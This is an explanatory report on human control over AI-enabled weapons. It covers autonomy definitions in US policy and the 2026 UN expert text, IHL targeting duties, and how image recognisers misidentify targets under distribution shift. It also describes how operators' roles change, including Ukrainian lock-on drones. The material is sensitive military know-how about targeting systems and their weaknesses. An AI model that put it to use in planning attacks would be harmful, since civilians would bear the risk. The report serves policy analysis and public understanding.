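# Human control over weapons with AI functions: how they differ from older weapons and how the operator's role changes

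## What is a weapon with AI functions, and who makes its decisions?

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon system that uses AI software to find, choose or attack a target, or to help a person do so. The term applies whether or not a person approves the attack, so it covers both a program that searches drone video for rocket launchers and an armed drone that picks out a vehicle and dives on it unaided. Countries already develop and use weapons that can select targets and use force against them without human intervention, as the news agency AFP reported in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). An attack involves a chain of decisions, which people and software can divide in many ways.

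### The steps of an attack

Suppose an army wants to destroy a rocket launcher that keeps firing from a wood. It must first find an object that could be the launcher, then identify it as a launcher rather than a timber lorry, and as the enemy's. If the launcher drives off, the army has to track it. The army then decides whether to attack, with which weapon and when. After the strike, it assesses what the weapon hit and decides whether to fire again.

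An observer with binoculars, a commander and a gun crew can do all of this without a computer. Software can now help with every step. It can flag a warm, lorry-sized shape in infrared video, label it, follow it from frame to frame, rank it against other targets, steer a munition into it and compare pictures from before and after the blast. When software also takes over the decision, it typically applies a condition people set earlier, such as to attack any vehicle with a certain radar signature inside a given area before six o'clock, so no person has to look at the particular vehicle that meets the condition.

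Selecting a target and applying force to it are called the critical functions. They happen mostly at the decision and strike stages, but there is no sharp line between identifying an object and selecting it, and lawyers disagree about how much the word "select" covers.

### Autonomy and AI are separate properties

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage (attack) targets without further action by an operator. It does not need AI. The clearest example is the landmine. A soldier buries it, arms it and leaves, and it explodes when a foot or a wheel presses hard enough on the plate. Al Qubaisi (2025), in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, counts anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines among defensive autonomous weapons. Every autonomous weapon has a target profile, the set of sensor readings or learned features that makes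 it treat an object as a target. A simple mine's profile is a single weight.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's definition of AI as an engineered system that works towards objectives people have set, produces outputs such as predictions or recommendations, learns from data and can improve its own behaviour. A mine does none of this. A target-ranking program may do all of it, but it produces only a list, and an officer has to order the strike with some other weapon. Software can also rank targets without AI. Decision-support software dates from the 1970s, and the early versions relied on elaborate decision trees that people built by hand.

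"Uses AI" describes a weapon's technology, while "autonomous" means that the weapon can attack without a person, so neither term implies the other.

### Three groups of systems

A **decision-support system** proposes or ranks targets for people to approve, and does not itself fire. Some software that armed forces use for decision support only organizes intelligence, without proposing targets. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product of the US company Palantir, which merges data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media. Image-recognition models identify and track vehicles or structures, language models search text for clues to locations and intentions, and users can write rules that trigger alerts. Clearview AI offered Ukraine a far narrower system, a face-recognition tool whose reliability Wood and colleagues call unclear.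 The company claims to have gathered two billion images of faces from Russian social media.

With **semi-autonomous weapons**, the operator chooses the target and the weapon does some of the remaining work, such as homing in on it. The term comes from the US Department of Defense policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. Wood and colleagues call a newer variety "last mile targeting". For example, an operator flies an attack drone towards a tank and marks the tank on the screen. If enemy jamming then cuts the radio link, software on board tracks the tank's image and steers the drone for the final stretch.

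**Autonomous weapons** select and attack targets by themselves. People still decide to attack, but their decision is more general. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper from the British campaign group Article 36, describes attacks in which the planners do not fix the exact time and place of the strike. After activation, sensors gather data, algorithms compare it with target profiles encoded beforehand, and a match leads to the strike.

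The table shows the usual division of the work. Real systems vary, above all in the first three steps.

| Step | Decision-support system | Semi-autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Software, with analysts | Person, often with software's help | Software, within an area people set |
| Identify | Software suggests, a person confirms | Person, often with software's help | Software, by matching a target profile |
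| Track | Software or a person | Mostly software | Software |
| Decide | Person | Person | People in general terms beforehand, software for the particular object |
| Strike | People, using a separate weapon | Person launches, software guides | Software |
| Assess | Either | Either | Either |

One product can belong to more than one group. Some weapons have a mode in which the operator picks each target and another in which the software does. The US Department of Defense treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous when deciding who must approve its development. A swarm, in which many munitions act together, can also belong to either group, depending on whether a person chose what it attacks.

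### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role during an attack. The "loop" is the cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop if each attack needs their approval, on the loop if the weapon proceeds by itself but they can veto the attack while it is under way, and out of the loop if they can do neither.

The first two differ in practice when the operator does nothing. A weapon with a person in the loop then does not fire, while one with a person on the loop does.

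Directive 3000.09 doesn't use these phrases. Its closest equivalent to a person on the loop is the "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", which lets operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Such a weapon still counts as autonomous because it can attack without further input. These weapons are typically used to defend ships or bases against incoming missiles, which may be too numerous or arrive too quickly for a person to approve each shot.

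The loop terms do not correspond one to one with the three groups. An autonomous weapon may have a person on the loop or out of it. With a fire-and-forget missile, which needs no guidance from the operator after launch, the operator is in the loop until launch and out of it afterwards. A decision-support system cannot fire, so somebody must always act on its output, but the loop terms do not indicate how closely that person checked the proposal.

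### Operator, commander, legal adviser, developer

The operator activates, steers, approves or supervises the weapon. The commander orders its use and, for an autonomous weapon, sets where and for how long the software may choose targets and what kinds of object it may attack. Under the US directive, both must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when forces may open fire. The most senior field commanders must also limit the weapon to the uses for which the department designed, tested and approved it.

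Developers finish most of their work long before the battle. They decide what the weapon will treat as a tank by choosing its sensors and writing or training its target profile. They also build the operator's controls. The US Department of Defense wants those controls to be easy for a trained operator to understand, give clear feedback on the system's status and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

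For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, US policy calls for a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before fielding. During operations, military lawyers advise commanders on planned attacks, but the commander decides whether to carry them out.

### Two official definitions

The US directive took effect in January 2023. Its definitions were still in place, and under dispute, in July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating them. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage ...". It defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", so, as the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) points out, any judgement the definitions reserve to the operator is made by a human.

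A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is "intended to only engage" individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Software may find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank selected targets, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target, as long as the operator still chooses the targets. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a type, such as a model of tank.

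Homing munitions that lock on to a target only after launch are close to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The seeker in the nose cannot distinguish the tanks the operator chose from other tanks. The department classes these munitions as semi-autonomous because crews follow tactics and procedures meant to ensure that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The operator therefore chooses the targets through the timing and aim of the launch.

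The directive covers lethal and non-lethal force but leaves out mines, cyber capabilities, unguided munitions and munitions that the operator guides by hand. A landmine therefore falls outside the policy, even though it is autonomous in the ordinary sense of the definition.

The newer, international text is a report that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. Member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, set up the group. The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that most of the report concerns prohibitions, human judgement and accountability. Paragraph 25 characterises the weapons themselves.

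*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The word "combination" means the system need not be a single object. One sensor in a network may detect a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may confirm it as a target, and a launcher in a third place may fire. Sari notes that these parts can change roles from one attack to the next, so people may not be able to say in advance which combination makes up the weapon.

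Before the group adopted paragraph 25, the Chair put on record that delegations had understood it to apply based on a system's capability. The group had considered proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function, but had not adopted them. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," the Chair said, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. On that reading, a drone that can attack unaided falls within the paragraph even if its makers expected an operator to approve every strike. The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon "is intended" to do, so the United States might classify the same drone differently.

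The Chair also explained that a "specific group of targets", a phrase used later in the paragraph, is one that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people specify only a category, such as "tanks of this model in this valley", and the system works out which objects to attack, it remains within the characterisation. If they specify "those six tanks at the crossroads", they have chosen the group themselves, and a weapon that can attack nothing else would seem to fall outside the characterisation. The US rule on specific target groups makes much the same distinction, except that under it the operator chooses the group, while the Chair's wording also includes planners and commanders.

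### Three duties in attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack with any of these systems. Three of its duties bear most directly on the choice of targets, and an example involving a bus can illustrate all three. The example comes from a *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this law.

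*Distinction* requires attackers to target only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops can become a lawful target while it serves that purpose. Once it goes back to carrying only civilians, it is protected again, though it looks the same to a camera.

*Proportionality* forbids attacking a lawful target if the attacker expects the harm to civilians and civilian property to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If the bus is full of soldiers but has stopped beside a crowded market, the commander has to weigh the likely deaths in the market against the value of stopping the soldiers.

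*Precautions in attack* require the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm, including by choosing the weapon and timing. The commander might wait until the bus reaches an empty stretch of road, and must call off the strike if it becomes clear that schoolchildren have replaced the soldiers on board.

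## How does a weapon with AI find a target, and how did older weapons do it?

Most weapons that find their own targets measure weight, sound, heat or radio waves, and attack when the reading meets criteria that engineers wrote. A weapon with an image recogniser gets far more information from its camera, though even a camera cannot show whether the passengers in a closed bus are soldiers or schoolchildren. Its criteria come from a training process, and nobody has written them down.

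### Weight, sound and heat

A pressure mine measures only the weight on its plate, and the designer chooses how much sets it off. An anti-personnel mine explodes under a footstep, while an anti-vehicle mine usually needs well over a hundred kilograms, so a person normally won't set it off but a school bus will. The plate reacts the same way to a soldier and a farmer, even twenty years after the war. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, stresses that a mine is passive, meaning that a person or vehicle has to set it off. Whom it kills therefore depends mostly on where soldiers buried it.

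A homing torpedo carries underwater microphones. It either steers towards the noise of a ship's propellers and engines, or sends out pulses of sound and steers towards the echoes. A heat-seeking missile has an infrared sensor in its nose and turns to keep a hot object, such as an aircraft's exhaust, in the middle of the sensor's view. Both weapons have a fuse that sets off the warhead on contact or close by. The simpler versions follow any strong source of sound or heat, so ships tow noisemakers and pilots drop burning flares to draw them away.

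People normally choose the ship or aircraft before they launch a guided munition. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that the vast majority of these weapons used autonomy only to find, track and hit targets that people had already assigned. It named a few exceptions. Crews can give the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile an area and a type of target. Its software then rejects anything, reportedly including buses, cars and buildings, that does not match the radar image of an armoured vehicle. For Norway's Naval Strike Missile, operators turn photographs of ships into silhouettes and three-dimensional infrared models, which the missile compares with the view from its seeker. The manufacturer, Kongsberg, put the chance of hitting a civilian ship by mistake at close to zero.

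### Harpy, which homes in on radar

Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Harpy attacks air-defence radars. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it "fully autonomous" in the brochure *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025) and advertises that crews can launch it without knowing where the target is.

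Before launching Harpy, the crew programs a route and a search area. When Harpy reaches the area, it switches on a receiver that picks up radar transmissions. Software compares each transmission's signature with a stored library of hostile radars, and if it finds a match, the aircraft dives at the transmitter. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, Harpy breaks off the attack. According to SIPRI, the software may also follow a list of priorities and turn to secondary targets if it cannot find the preferred ones. The newer Harpy NG can search for nine hours.

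According to Sari, people decide three things in advance: that hostile air-defence radars are a lawful category of target, which signatures belong in the library, and how close a match has to be. Sari also observes that Harpy confirms its target by the hostile transmission, which is the feature that defines the category. The mechanism is fairly dependable because the match requires no further judgement about what the object is. But the receiver registers only radio waves, so it cannot detect a family sheltering beside the antenna.

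### Phalanx, which follows rules

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft that have got past their other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15*, Phalanx entered service in 1980 and can, by itself, search for, detect, evaluate and track targets, fire at them, and check whether it has destroyed them. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute, so its 1,550-round magazine lasts about 20 seconds.

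The radar repeatedly measures an object's position. According to SIPRI, the software uses these measurements to check whether the object is coming closer, whether it will hit the ship if it stays on its predicted path, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects on course for the ship and within a set range of speeds, which the crew can adjust by hand.

None of these checks establishes whose aircraft or missile it is. Some larger air-defence systems send a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but guns like Phalanx rarely have this equipment. The query can also only confirm friends, because neither an enemy aircraft nor a civilian airliner will answer correctly. The rules work because very little at sea flies straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. SIPRI notes that the land version of Phalanx engages only incoming projectiles, while the naval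 version can also fire at fast boats, and attributes the difference mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong target on land.

### A drone with a trained recogniser

A parked tank with its engine off transmits nothing, gives off little heat and is not approaching anyone. To find it, a drone needs a camera and software that can pick out tanks in pictures. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar-image research, separates this work into two stages. Detection finds the parts of a large image that may contain a target, and classification names the object.

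Developers usually build a recogniser by supervised learning. They collect thousands of pictures and label each with what it shows, such as "tank", "lorry" or "bus". *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes the common practice of splitting the collection at random into a training set and a test set.

The recogniser is a neural network, a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes in pixel values and produces a score for each label. At first the scores are useless. A training program compares them with the correct label, changes every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and moves on to the next pictures. After many rounds, the early stages of the calculation typically respond to edges and textures, and the later stages to combinations of them, perhaps a row of wheels or a long barrel. Engineers don't choose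 these learned features, which may include things that merely tended to appear near tanks in the training pictures.

The network gives each new picture a confidence score, such as 0.93 for "tank". The drone treats the object as a target if the score is above a threshold that people have set. Depending on the weapon, the software then marks the object on an operator's screen or steers the drone into it.

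Sari contrasts Harpy with the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that uses such a recogniser and is made by the Israeli company Rafael. The operator normally assigns each bomb a particular target. If an army instead sent the bomb to search an area by itself, it would identify targets by "proxy features", learned features that stand in for the properties that matter in law. Its reliability would depend on how well those features matched the legal properties.

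How well a weapon with AI recognizes a target depends on the images used to train its software. The South Korean company Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile, Cheongeom, whose software was trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues point out that these frames would run for between 3.7 and 9.25 hours as video, depending on the frame rate. They doubt whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill a vehicle's crew.

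### Missed targets and false matches

Wherever people put the threshold, they accept some errors. With a low threshold, the drone finds the tank half hidden under branches but also flags the tractor, and raising the threshold enough to ignore the tractor makes it miss the tank. Better training can reduce both kinds of error, but for a given recogniser, moving the threshold reduces one kind only by increasing the other.

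Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. Its recogniser detects 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. On average, it will flag 9.5 targets and 19.8 of the other 990 objects, so only about 32% of the flagged objects are targets. If the drone attacks whatever it flags, about two of every three attacks will hit the wrong thing, even though the recogniser is right about 95% of targets and 98% of other objects.

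The table adds two other thresholds for the same 1,000 objects. All the error rates are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Targets detected | Other objects wrongly flagged | Objects flagged in total | Share of flagged objects that are targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.5% | about 13 | about 62% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | about 29 | about 32% |
| Low | 99% | 10% | about 109 | about 9% |

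If the drone, with the middle threshold, flies over an armoured column and its supply vehicles, where 500 of the 1,000 objects are targets, it flags 475 targets and 10 other objects, so about 98% of what it flags is a target. The software is the same in both places. In general, if *p* is the proportion of targets among the objects, *d* the share of targets detected and *f* the share of other objects wrongly flagged, then the share of flagged objects that are targets is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is very small, most flagged objects are false matches.

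With the middle threshold, a flagged object is more likely than not to be a target only if targets make up more than about 2% of all objects. Norway's military manual, which Sari quotes, permits an attack only if the person or object is more likely than not a lawful target. A commander relying on the match alone could meet that standard over the column but would fail it over the area with 10 targets.

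A manufacturer cannot state how reliable a weapon's matches are without knowing where an army will use it, and a confidence score of 0.93 does not mean that 93% of objects given that score are tanks. The proportion of military vehicles among those that set off a mine also depends on where and when it is used. On a road that only an enemy army uses, nearly every vehicle heavy enough to set off a mine is military, but after the army leaves, nearly all are civilian. Commanders can make a weapon more likely to strike a military target by confining it to areas and times in which few civilians are present.

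### When the battlefield differs from the training pictures

The example kept the error rates fixed, but in practice they change too, because a recogniser works best on images that resemble its training pictures. Engineers call a mismatch between the two *distribution shift*, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several forms. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different, for instance because it is darker or hazier. In a label shift, each kind of object looks the same as before but has become more or less common, as when the drone moves from the column to the area with 10 targets. In a concept shift, the picture stays the same but the right label changes, as when the bus goes back to civilian service after carrying troops. Adding more pictures of buses will not solve this, because the bus looks the same in both roles.

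Drones and aircraft can take radar images at night and through cloud. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network on a standard set of such images showing ten military vehicles, and it identified the vehicle correctly in 99.1% of the test images. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground without the vehicle, and trained the network again. It still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground in the training and test images was so alike that the network could often identify the vehicle from the ground alone.

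Shaya used a newer set of radar images, of 40 types of civilian vehicle, to train a network on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil. The network was right 96.8% of the time on new images from the same places, but only 22.8% of the time in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Hiding the background raised the lower figure to 30.8%, so the unfamiliar surroundings had caused some of the errors. Accuracy also fell when the radar's downward angle changed. Networks trained at one angle scored 83–89% at that angle, but averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

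In another of Shaya's tests, most vehicle types had training images from the angle used in the test, but a few did not. The network labeled most images of those few as a type it had seen from that angle. Its accuracy on them was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images from that angle. Similarly, if an army trained a weapon on thousands of images of enemy launchers but very few of local farm machinery, the weapon might mistake farm machinery for a launcher.

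The 22.8% figure is not an estimate of any real weapon's accuracy, because these were research networks looking at civilian vehicles, and choosing among 40 names is harder than separating tanks from everything else. The size of the drop is still relevant to weapons, and a test score near 97% did not predict it.

Makers of AI-guided drones seldom publish hit rates. The closest thing to a field result is a test by Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). They cut 289 pictures of vehicles out of three public videos from Ukraine and asked a general-purpose image model to name each vehicle's function, such as troop carrier or self-propelled artillery. The same model was right in 88% of cases on one video, 81% on another and only 45% on the third. They attribute the variation to video quality. The sample is small and nobody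 had trained the model for the task, so a purpose-built recogniser might well do better.

Weather can cause this sort of failure. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, another TNO team (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) covered parts of pictures of 18 types of military vehicle with simulated obstacles. One model's accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points when vertical bars representing trees hid about 80% of the picture. It fell by 60.2 points when simulated rain hid the same area, although a person planning a mission would probably worry more about the trees.

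### Decisions that cannot be read off as rules

If Phalanx fires at the wrong aircraft, investigators can check the recorded range, path and speed against its limits, find the condition that allowed the shot, and change it. The AI models in van Woerden and colleagues' main comparison had between 90 million and nearly 1.9 billion adjustable numbers. Investigators can read all these numbers and still not learn why the software mistook a tractor for a tank.

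The South Korean magazine article *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (Hankyoreh 21, 2026) describes a hypothetical recogniser that developers train to find fighters with rifles, but that instead detects people holding something long and thin. It passes its tests because everyone holding a long object in the pictures is a fighter. In a town, it also matches civilians with umbrellas or crutches. Nobody can find this error by inspecting the software, although they could find a wrong speed limit in Phalanx that way. The usual remedy is to retrain the recogniser with better pictures and test it again.

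Engineers have partial tools for explaining a score, such as heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affected it. Van Woerden and colleagues used them to see why rain impaired recognition so much. With only 20% of the picture covered, the marked areas had begun to spread from the vehicle to the background, and at 70% most of them lay outside the vehicle. Heat maps are useful to developers, but they show where the software responded, and people still have to guess what it responded to. Finding a pattern means looking through large numbers of them, which a commander deciding whether to launch has no time to do. The GGE's draft of June 2026 would have required states to be able to predict and explain such weapons' behaviour sufficiently, but Hankyoreh 21 reports that the September text lacks this clause.

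### Behaviour that changes with an update

Armies also modify older weapons. They add signatures to Harpy's library and adjust the speed limits on Phalanx, and they can list each change. But retraining a recogniser may alter its response to any picture, including kinds it used to handle well.

Van Woerden and colleagues measured one such change. They took a model that correctly named 55.6% of the vehicles in clear pictures and retrained its final stage on military vehicles, which raised the figure to 88.0%. Its robustness score for snow, which is its average accuracy across all amounts of snow as a share of its accuracy in clear pictures, fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. Multiplying the two numbers gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before the update and 32% after it. The score fell because accuracy rose by 32 points in clear pictures but only about 2 points in snow. An operator who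 had come to trust the updated model in clear weather would greatly overestimate its accuracy in snow.

A small amount of extra training can also change a model's accuracy. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) gives results for five versions of one model, saved at different points in a single training run on radar images of military vehicles. The five versions averaged 95.8% accuracy, but the one saved at step 500 scored 92.6% and the one saved at step 600 scored 98.2%. Even the best version confused two Soviet-designed troop carriers, the tracked BMP-2 and the wheeled BTR-70. That error matters mainly when an ally uses one of them and the enemy uses the other.

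An army that updates its drones every few weeks has to retest them each time, and its operators may have to relearn when to trust them. The GGE's June draft also called for a legal review after changes to the targeting functions, but that clause has been removed too.

### Tests that cover a small part of the possible inputs

Testers can cover the rules of Phalanx fairly thoroughly, because they can vary course and speed in small steps and check the result at each. They can't do this with images, because there are too many possible ones. For a small greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 shades, the number of possible images has more than 120,000 digits. Nearly all of these are meaningless noise, but the rest still include every vehicle from every angle, in every light and behind every kind of bush. Alblas and colleagues accept that testing them all is not feasible, so developers judge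 a recogniser by its behaviour on a finite set of examples.

The choice of examples can make a system look more accurate than it is. Two pictures of the same lorry from almost the same angle are practically duplicates, and if a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, the test partly measures memory. Shaya refused to re-split the images at random for this reason. The most important examples may also be missing altogether, because some situations, such as civilians fleeing an artillery barrage in farm vehicles, are too rare, expensive or dangerous to photograph.

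Alblas and colleagues tried to find an image recogniser's weak points faster by having other AI models group its test pictures and describe what each group had in common. The method sorted military pictures by their surroundings, but the groups' descriptions overlapped, and the researchers concluded that the method is not ready to replace human checking.

An army can also keep monitoring the software after fielding it. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) explores automatic warnings that conditions have changed, using a search-and-rescue drone as its example, and notes that such monitoring may have to run on board with little computing power. In combat, nobody supplies the right answers, so the monitoring software has to estimate accuracy from the recogniser's own outputs. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar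 Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that a common way of estimating this tends to overestimate performance under distribution shift, when a commander most needs the warning. The paper proposes a correction that uses the mix of labels in the training data as its reference.

### Where AI makes finer distinctions

Older weapons also rely on stand-ins, but cruder ones. Weight is a very poor stand-in for "enemy vehicle", and a hot exhaust is only a little better. Even software marketed for recognition was limited not long ago. SIPRI's 2017 survey describes a surveillance drone, ScanEagle, whose detection software could only tell water from things that were not water. The largest model in van Woerden and colleagues' comparison, which covered 18 kinds of military vehicle, named the vehicle correctly in 88.5% of clear pictures without special training on those vehicles. A weapon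 with that ability could spare many civilian vehicles that a mine would not.

AI recognisers compare less favourably with Harpy and Phalanx. Those weapons use simple tests, but the tests are closely related to what makes an object a target. For Harpy, the target is a hostile radar in operation, and for Phalanx, it is an object about to hit the ship. An AI recogniser makes far more distinctions, any of which may depend on something irrelevant, such as the soil. The older weapons were also used for easier tasks. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a paper from a campaign coalition, describes most sensor-triggered weapons of the past as defensive, often kept in one place beside their operators, with fixed target profiles that limited what they could attack.

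Cameras and software trained to recognise targets remove many of those limits. IAI's smaller Mini Harpy adds a day camera and an infrared camera to the radar receiver. IAI advertises in *MINI HARPY Anti-Radiation & Electro-Optic Loitering Munition* (2025) that it can automatically search for and engage "stationary and moving targets of all types", including ones that transmit nothing. Experts disagree about whether such changes amount to a new kind of weapon, but the changes allow armies to send weapons after silent, parked vehicles in places with civilian traffic. In those places, targets are likely to be few and the backgrounds are likely to differ from those in the training pictures.

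## How does the operator's job change?

When software takes over part of an attack, the person who used to do that part usually gets a different task. A gunner who no longer aims may have to watch several drones at once, or check a label on a picture. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) likewise argues that automation in general changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An attack on a single vehicle, such as an armoured troop carrier, can involve at least five different jobs.

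### One vehicle, five jobs

A soldier with an unguided anti-tank rocket aims by hand. From perhaps 200 metres, the soldier sees the carrier through a simple sight, along with the road, the houses and anyone standing near them. The soldier decides whether the vehicle is hostile, when to fire and how far ahead of it to aim, and can take as long as the carrier stays in view to decide. The soldier can hold fire until pulling the trigger, but nobody can stop the rocket during its one or two seconds of flight.

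The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone sits kilometres away and watches video from a camera in its nose, often analogue and of poor quality. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, describes a demanding manual job in which the pilot controls the drone's tilt, rotation and power, and the signal can lag by two to three seconds. A carrier driving at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres in that time. The pilot has a few minutes to find and identify the carrier and, while the radio link holds, can turn the drone away until shortly before impact. The pilot must also deal with enemy jamming, in what Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, calls an "intense cat-and-mouse game" over radio frequencies.

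An operator who approves a machine's choice doesn't have to search for the target. Software scans the video from a drone overhead, draws a box round the carrier, labels it and displays a request for approval, perhaps with a map. The operator answers yes or no. If the carrier is parked, the operator may have minutes to decide, but only seconds if it is about to enter a village. Whether the operator can call off the attack after approving it depends on the weapon and the communications link.

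Under a veto, the system goes ahead unless the operator objects. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, simulated this with one person supervising four drones that were attacking air defences. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired each drone's weapon whenever the drone was at the right target at the right time. A yellow box appeared on the screen 30 seconds before arming and a red one 30 seconds before firing, and the operator could cancel either step. An operator doing this job with the carrier would have half a minute to notice the box, look at the vehicle and cancel the step, possibly while changing another drone's route.

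An operator who sets a mission in advance may never see the target. The operator works from a map, intelligence reports and perhaps the previous day's satellite pictures, and decides, for example, that the weapon may attack armoured troop carriers on a certain stretch of road between four and six in the morning. The planning may take hours or days, but nobody is watching at the moment of attack, so nobody can decide then whether it should go ahead. Unless the weapon has a recall link, the last chance to stop it is before launch. If villagers flee along the road at five o'clock, only a condition that someone wrote beforehand can stop the attack.

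### Drones that finish the attack by themselves

In the war in Ukraine, last-mile targeting has given operators a job between flying a drone by hand and approving a machine's choice. It is used mainly because of jamming. According to CSIS, Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut radio links within about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 7 to 11 seconds to cross that distance, which is when a manual pilot most needs to steer.

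CSIS describes the procedure for VGI-9, a widely used guidance system:

1. The pilot enters a PIN to unlock the targeting function, then flies towards the area while watching a reading of signal quality.
2. If jamming begins on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through it.
3. The pilot searches for the vehicle, checks it in an enlarged part of the picture and activates the lock.
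4. The software steers the drone into the vehicle. As long as the link lasts, the pilot can make small corrections, for example towards thinner armour.

If the link drops after the third step, the drone completes the attack anyway. The operator therefore makes the last human decision earlier than a pilot flying by hand does. CSIS reports that recognition software works at an average of 1 km in combat and lets drones lock on from up to 2 km in good conditions. At 100 km/h, those distances leave 36 to 72 seconds between the decision and the impact, long enough for the carrier to pull up beside a bus.

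Automatic final approach makes drones much more likely to hit their targets. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that most small FPV missions succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50%. With automatic final approach, the rate is 70 to 80%. If each drone has the same chance of success, the average number needed for one hit is 1 divided by that chance. That is seven to ten drones at the 10 to 15% rate and fewer than two with automatic final approach, which fits CSIS's statement that a target often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

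These figures are estimates from interviews, some with companies that sell the software, not results of a controlled trial. A hit means the drone landed within a "reasonable" distance of the aim point, which will probably damage a tank but may miss its weakest spot. The rates measure how often the drone reached whatever the pilot locked on to, not how often the pilot had picked the right vehicle.

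By August 2026 a large share of modern Ukrainian drones could lock on to a target, according to an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment cited in the Ukrainian news report *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (24 Канал, 2026). One of them, the Hornet, communicates with its pilot through a Starlink satellite terminal, a link that can fail during a steep dive even without jamming. The analyst stressed that the operator still chooses the target. Ukraine's defence ministry says its technology for drones that intercept other drones automates up to 95% of the process, leaving the operator only to designate the target. That percentage can understate the operator's role, because the remaining 5% includes the decision to attack.

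An army can keep a pilot in control of the final approach despite jamming by using fibre-optic drones. These trail a thin cable that carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that they now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. As long as the cable holds, the pilot can watch the carrier and turn the drone away until the end. However, the cable limits the drone's range and may snag or break.

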